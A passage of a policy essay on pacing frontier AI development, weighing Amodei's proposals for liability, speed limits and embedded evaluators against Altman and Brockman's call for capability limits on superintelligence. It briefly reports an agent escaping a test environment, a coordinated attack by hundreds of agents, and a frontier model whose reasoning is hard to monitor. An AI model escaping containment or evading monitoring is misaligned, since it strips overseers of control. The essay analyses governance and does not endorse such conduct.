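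Karpf goes too far when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In June Amodei had asked for government to have the power to block releases, and in September he asked governments to require evaluators. He might still want only the regulations that suit Anthropic. Rules that copy what a company already does will cost it less than they cost its competitors, even if the rules are good.

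Karpf (2026) wanted a more adversarial approach. In his newsletter piece *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he argued that companies would slow themselves down to avoid "being fined out of existence" if they were liable when their products hacked websites and governments strictly enforced that liability.

In November, Amodei (2026) partly agreed with this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that complying with new AI laws should not protect them from lawsuits. But he denied that liability is enough to ensure safety. He is right, because a company can pay only what it has. The botnet he fears could do more damage than the money from Anthropic's share sales would cover. Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt a company, liability gives the company little extra reason to avoid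 a bigger one.

### Speed limits and a six-week delay

Amodei's November essay outlined a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and control the pace of frontier development more generally. He wanted a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas.

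The speed limits would fill the main gap in his June proposal by restricting what companies do with AI inside their own laboratories. They would also be harder to enforce than a ban on releasing a model. An inspector can see whether a product is on sale, but would need to follow a company's research closely to know how much of it AI was doing. The law would therefore need embedded evaluators.

Anthropic took some steps before any law required them. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and protect the model from theft. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build later ones.

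These steps will probably slow AI very little. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments and other labs' work continue in the meantime. Researchers can also keep using the previous model during each 14-day wait, so they lose only the extra help the new model would have given. The delays are more useful as practice for a longer delay, and as evidence that a company about to compete for customers on behalf of shareholders will accept some sacrifice.

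Amodei hopes that such steps will spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When new recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become more interested in the practice because they want to hire the same people. He concedes that this works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

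Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic is therefore running two races, one toward safer practices and one toward superintelligence, and draws its rivals into both. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate". He also pointed to Amodei's admission that the race to the top works to some extent from second place. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep part of its influence. Amodei could answer that less influence might not be enough, but neither man has measured how a company's influence on its rivals changes with its position.

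Mowshowitz found the recruiting story appealing but noted that applicants may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants them to. That would give other companies a false idea of how much the practice matters to recruits. He agreed with Amodei that states should be free to pass stronger safety laws and that liability is necessary but not enough. His more fundamental objection was that Amodei gave no argument for his claim that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. If that claim is wrong, the procedures could fail even when outside evaluators confirm that a company followed all of them.

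### Altman on power in too few hands

In *Our principles*, Altman wrote that either "a small handful of companies" would control superintelligence or people would hold power "in a decentralised way", as quoted in Newswav's *OpenAI outlines plans to create superhuman AI*. He preferred the second. But both can happen at once, as Komoroske's warning about super-assistants suggests, if billions of people use systems that a few companies control.

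Altman also expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". That gives outsiders a role but leaves OpenAI to judge when such a period begins and ends.

In August he warned that control of AI could end up in too few hands. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said that no person or small group should be able to dominate everyone else, and that "no one company or oligopoly" should control the economy. It also said that it should not be trivially easy for one malicious person to harm millions. OpenAI took the risk of misuse more seriously here than Barak did when he argued for spreading power widely. These goals are hard to balance, because the restrictions that stop a terrorist from misusing a model give more power to the company that imposes them.

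The same reasoning counts against building a single superintelligence. If several companies have comparable systems, each can help expose or resist another's abuses, whereas the owner of a lone system has no comparable rival to do this. But competition also pushes every company to move faster, so Altman has to find a way to slow the race without leaving one winner.

According to reports in October, he saw three ways the race might end: an international inspectorate, a merger of the leading labs, or the dominance of one company. Only the inspectorate fits comfortably with his principles. He has warned against one company becoming dominant. A merger would remove the pressure to race among its members, but it would also put the best AI under a single owner. OpenAI considered something similar in its 2018 charter, where it promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came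 close to AGI first, and to help it instead. A merger would need many more outside checks than the charter mentioned, because no rival would be left to restrain the merged lab.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future* in OpenAI's name. They gave people's control over the future as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Altman had made the same point early that month, when he warned against surrendering decisions to advanced systems, according to Free Press Journal's *People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future*.

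They proposed two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence can be, and that these limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that a lab should show its safeguards are good enough before it passes each capability threshold. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future by building it.

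The reasoning has changed since *The Gentle Singularity*, where Altman wanted to solve alignment first and then distribute superintelligence widely. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes the most important warning, that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". On this view, alignment is not enough, because people who can't follow what a system is doing can't tell whether it is still serving them, and they have lost control even if it is.

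Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress with perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave beforehand to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one in two lowers the perplexity to 2.

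Perplexity is easy to measure and improves fairly smoothly as models grow, so it is useful for tracking progress. But it is a poor measure of how models compare with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models of the time. A limit "relative to people" would therefore need a different test.

It also describes a single model, not how a company uses that model. A model has the same perplexity whether one copy is running or a million. The Hugging Face attack came from hundreds of agents working together, and Amodei's country of geniuses would get much of its power from the number of copies and their speed. A lab could therefore stay within a limit on intelligence and still build something nobody could supervise.

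Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who first proposed the measure, admits that perplexity is also hard to compare between labs and doesn't measure what a model gains by reasoning before it answers. Faisal notes that outsiders can't check OpenAI's published scores because the company calculated them on its own private code. Private text is useful because a model is less likely to have seen it in training, but an independent tester could hold the text instead and run every lab's models on it. The tester could also score models per character rather than per token, since labs divide text into tokens differently.

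The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model is doing. That is a more useful test than perplexity, and OpenAI may already have trouble passing it. In September, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the lack of monitorability in GPT-6 Astra was alarming. Altman and Brockman could make their proposal much more concrete by saying whether Astra would pass this test.

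Constantin noted that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't. They wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Altman had likewise left the "broad bounds" to society in 2025, and he still has not said how society could decide. Faisal added that, unlike Amodei, they mentioned no role for government, though Altman had told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

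Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Downes is right that no limits currently bind OpenAI. The rule that limits can rise as human capabilities grow makes the problem worse if those capabilities include what people can do with AI's help, because each better model would make its users more capable and so justify a better model. But Downes gives the principle too little credit. Few companies volunteer a reason to stop improving their main product, and by accepting that even perfectly aligned AI can be too powerful, OpenAI has given regulators and critics a standard to hold it to.

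### What if a rival refuses?

Landymore joked that Altman worries about AI moving too fast as if he could do nothing about it. Altman and Brockman answer that labs need shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They pointed out that after an agent escaped from a test environment, OpenAI paused training its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". That pause lasted less than two weeks, which a company can manage without an agreement, but it probably couldn't take the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

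American law makes a private agreement to slow down difficult because competitors who jointly promise to delay their products may be forming an illegal cartel. This is one reason Amodei said that some forms of coordination would need government support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the large AI companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law "a ruse", but accepts that safety talks should go ahead and suggests how to structure them. The suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to agree on a slowdown could also agree on terms that keep out smaller rivals. Under the five-part law in Amodei's November essay, companies would not need to make any agreement with one another. Congress would limit the pace of development, and the government, rather than competitors, would deal with a lab that refused to comply.

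Congress can't bind a lab in China, so Amodei proposes to keep restricting China's access to chips while seeking limited cooperation. He welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. With chip controls, democracies can safely slow down only by as much as the lead those controls preserve. If China is a year behind, democracies that slow down by two years will lose their lead unless China slows down too. The two countries could use a hotline to warn each other about an accident, but it wouldn't commit either of them to slow down.

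The companies have also said what they might do alone. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Pachocki's position in September was that OpenAI would withhold further scaling as needed, even if nobody else did, but could not solve the problem by itself. But Altman has told staff that OpenAI must not fall behind. He and Pachocki may both be sincere, because a company can intend to stop in an emergency and still race until it sees one. Each company decides for itself what counts as an emergency, while a rival may be only weeks behind.
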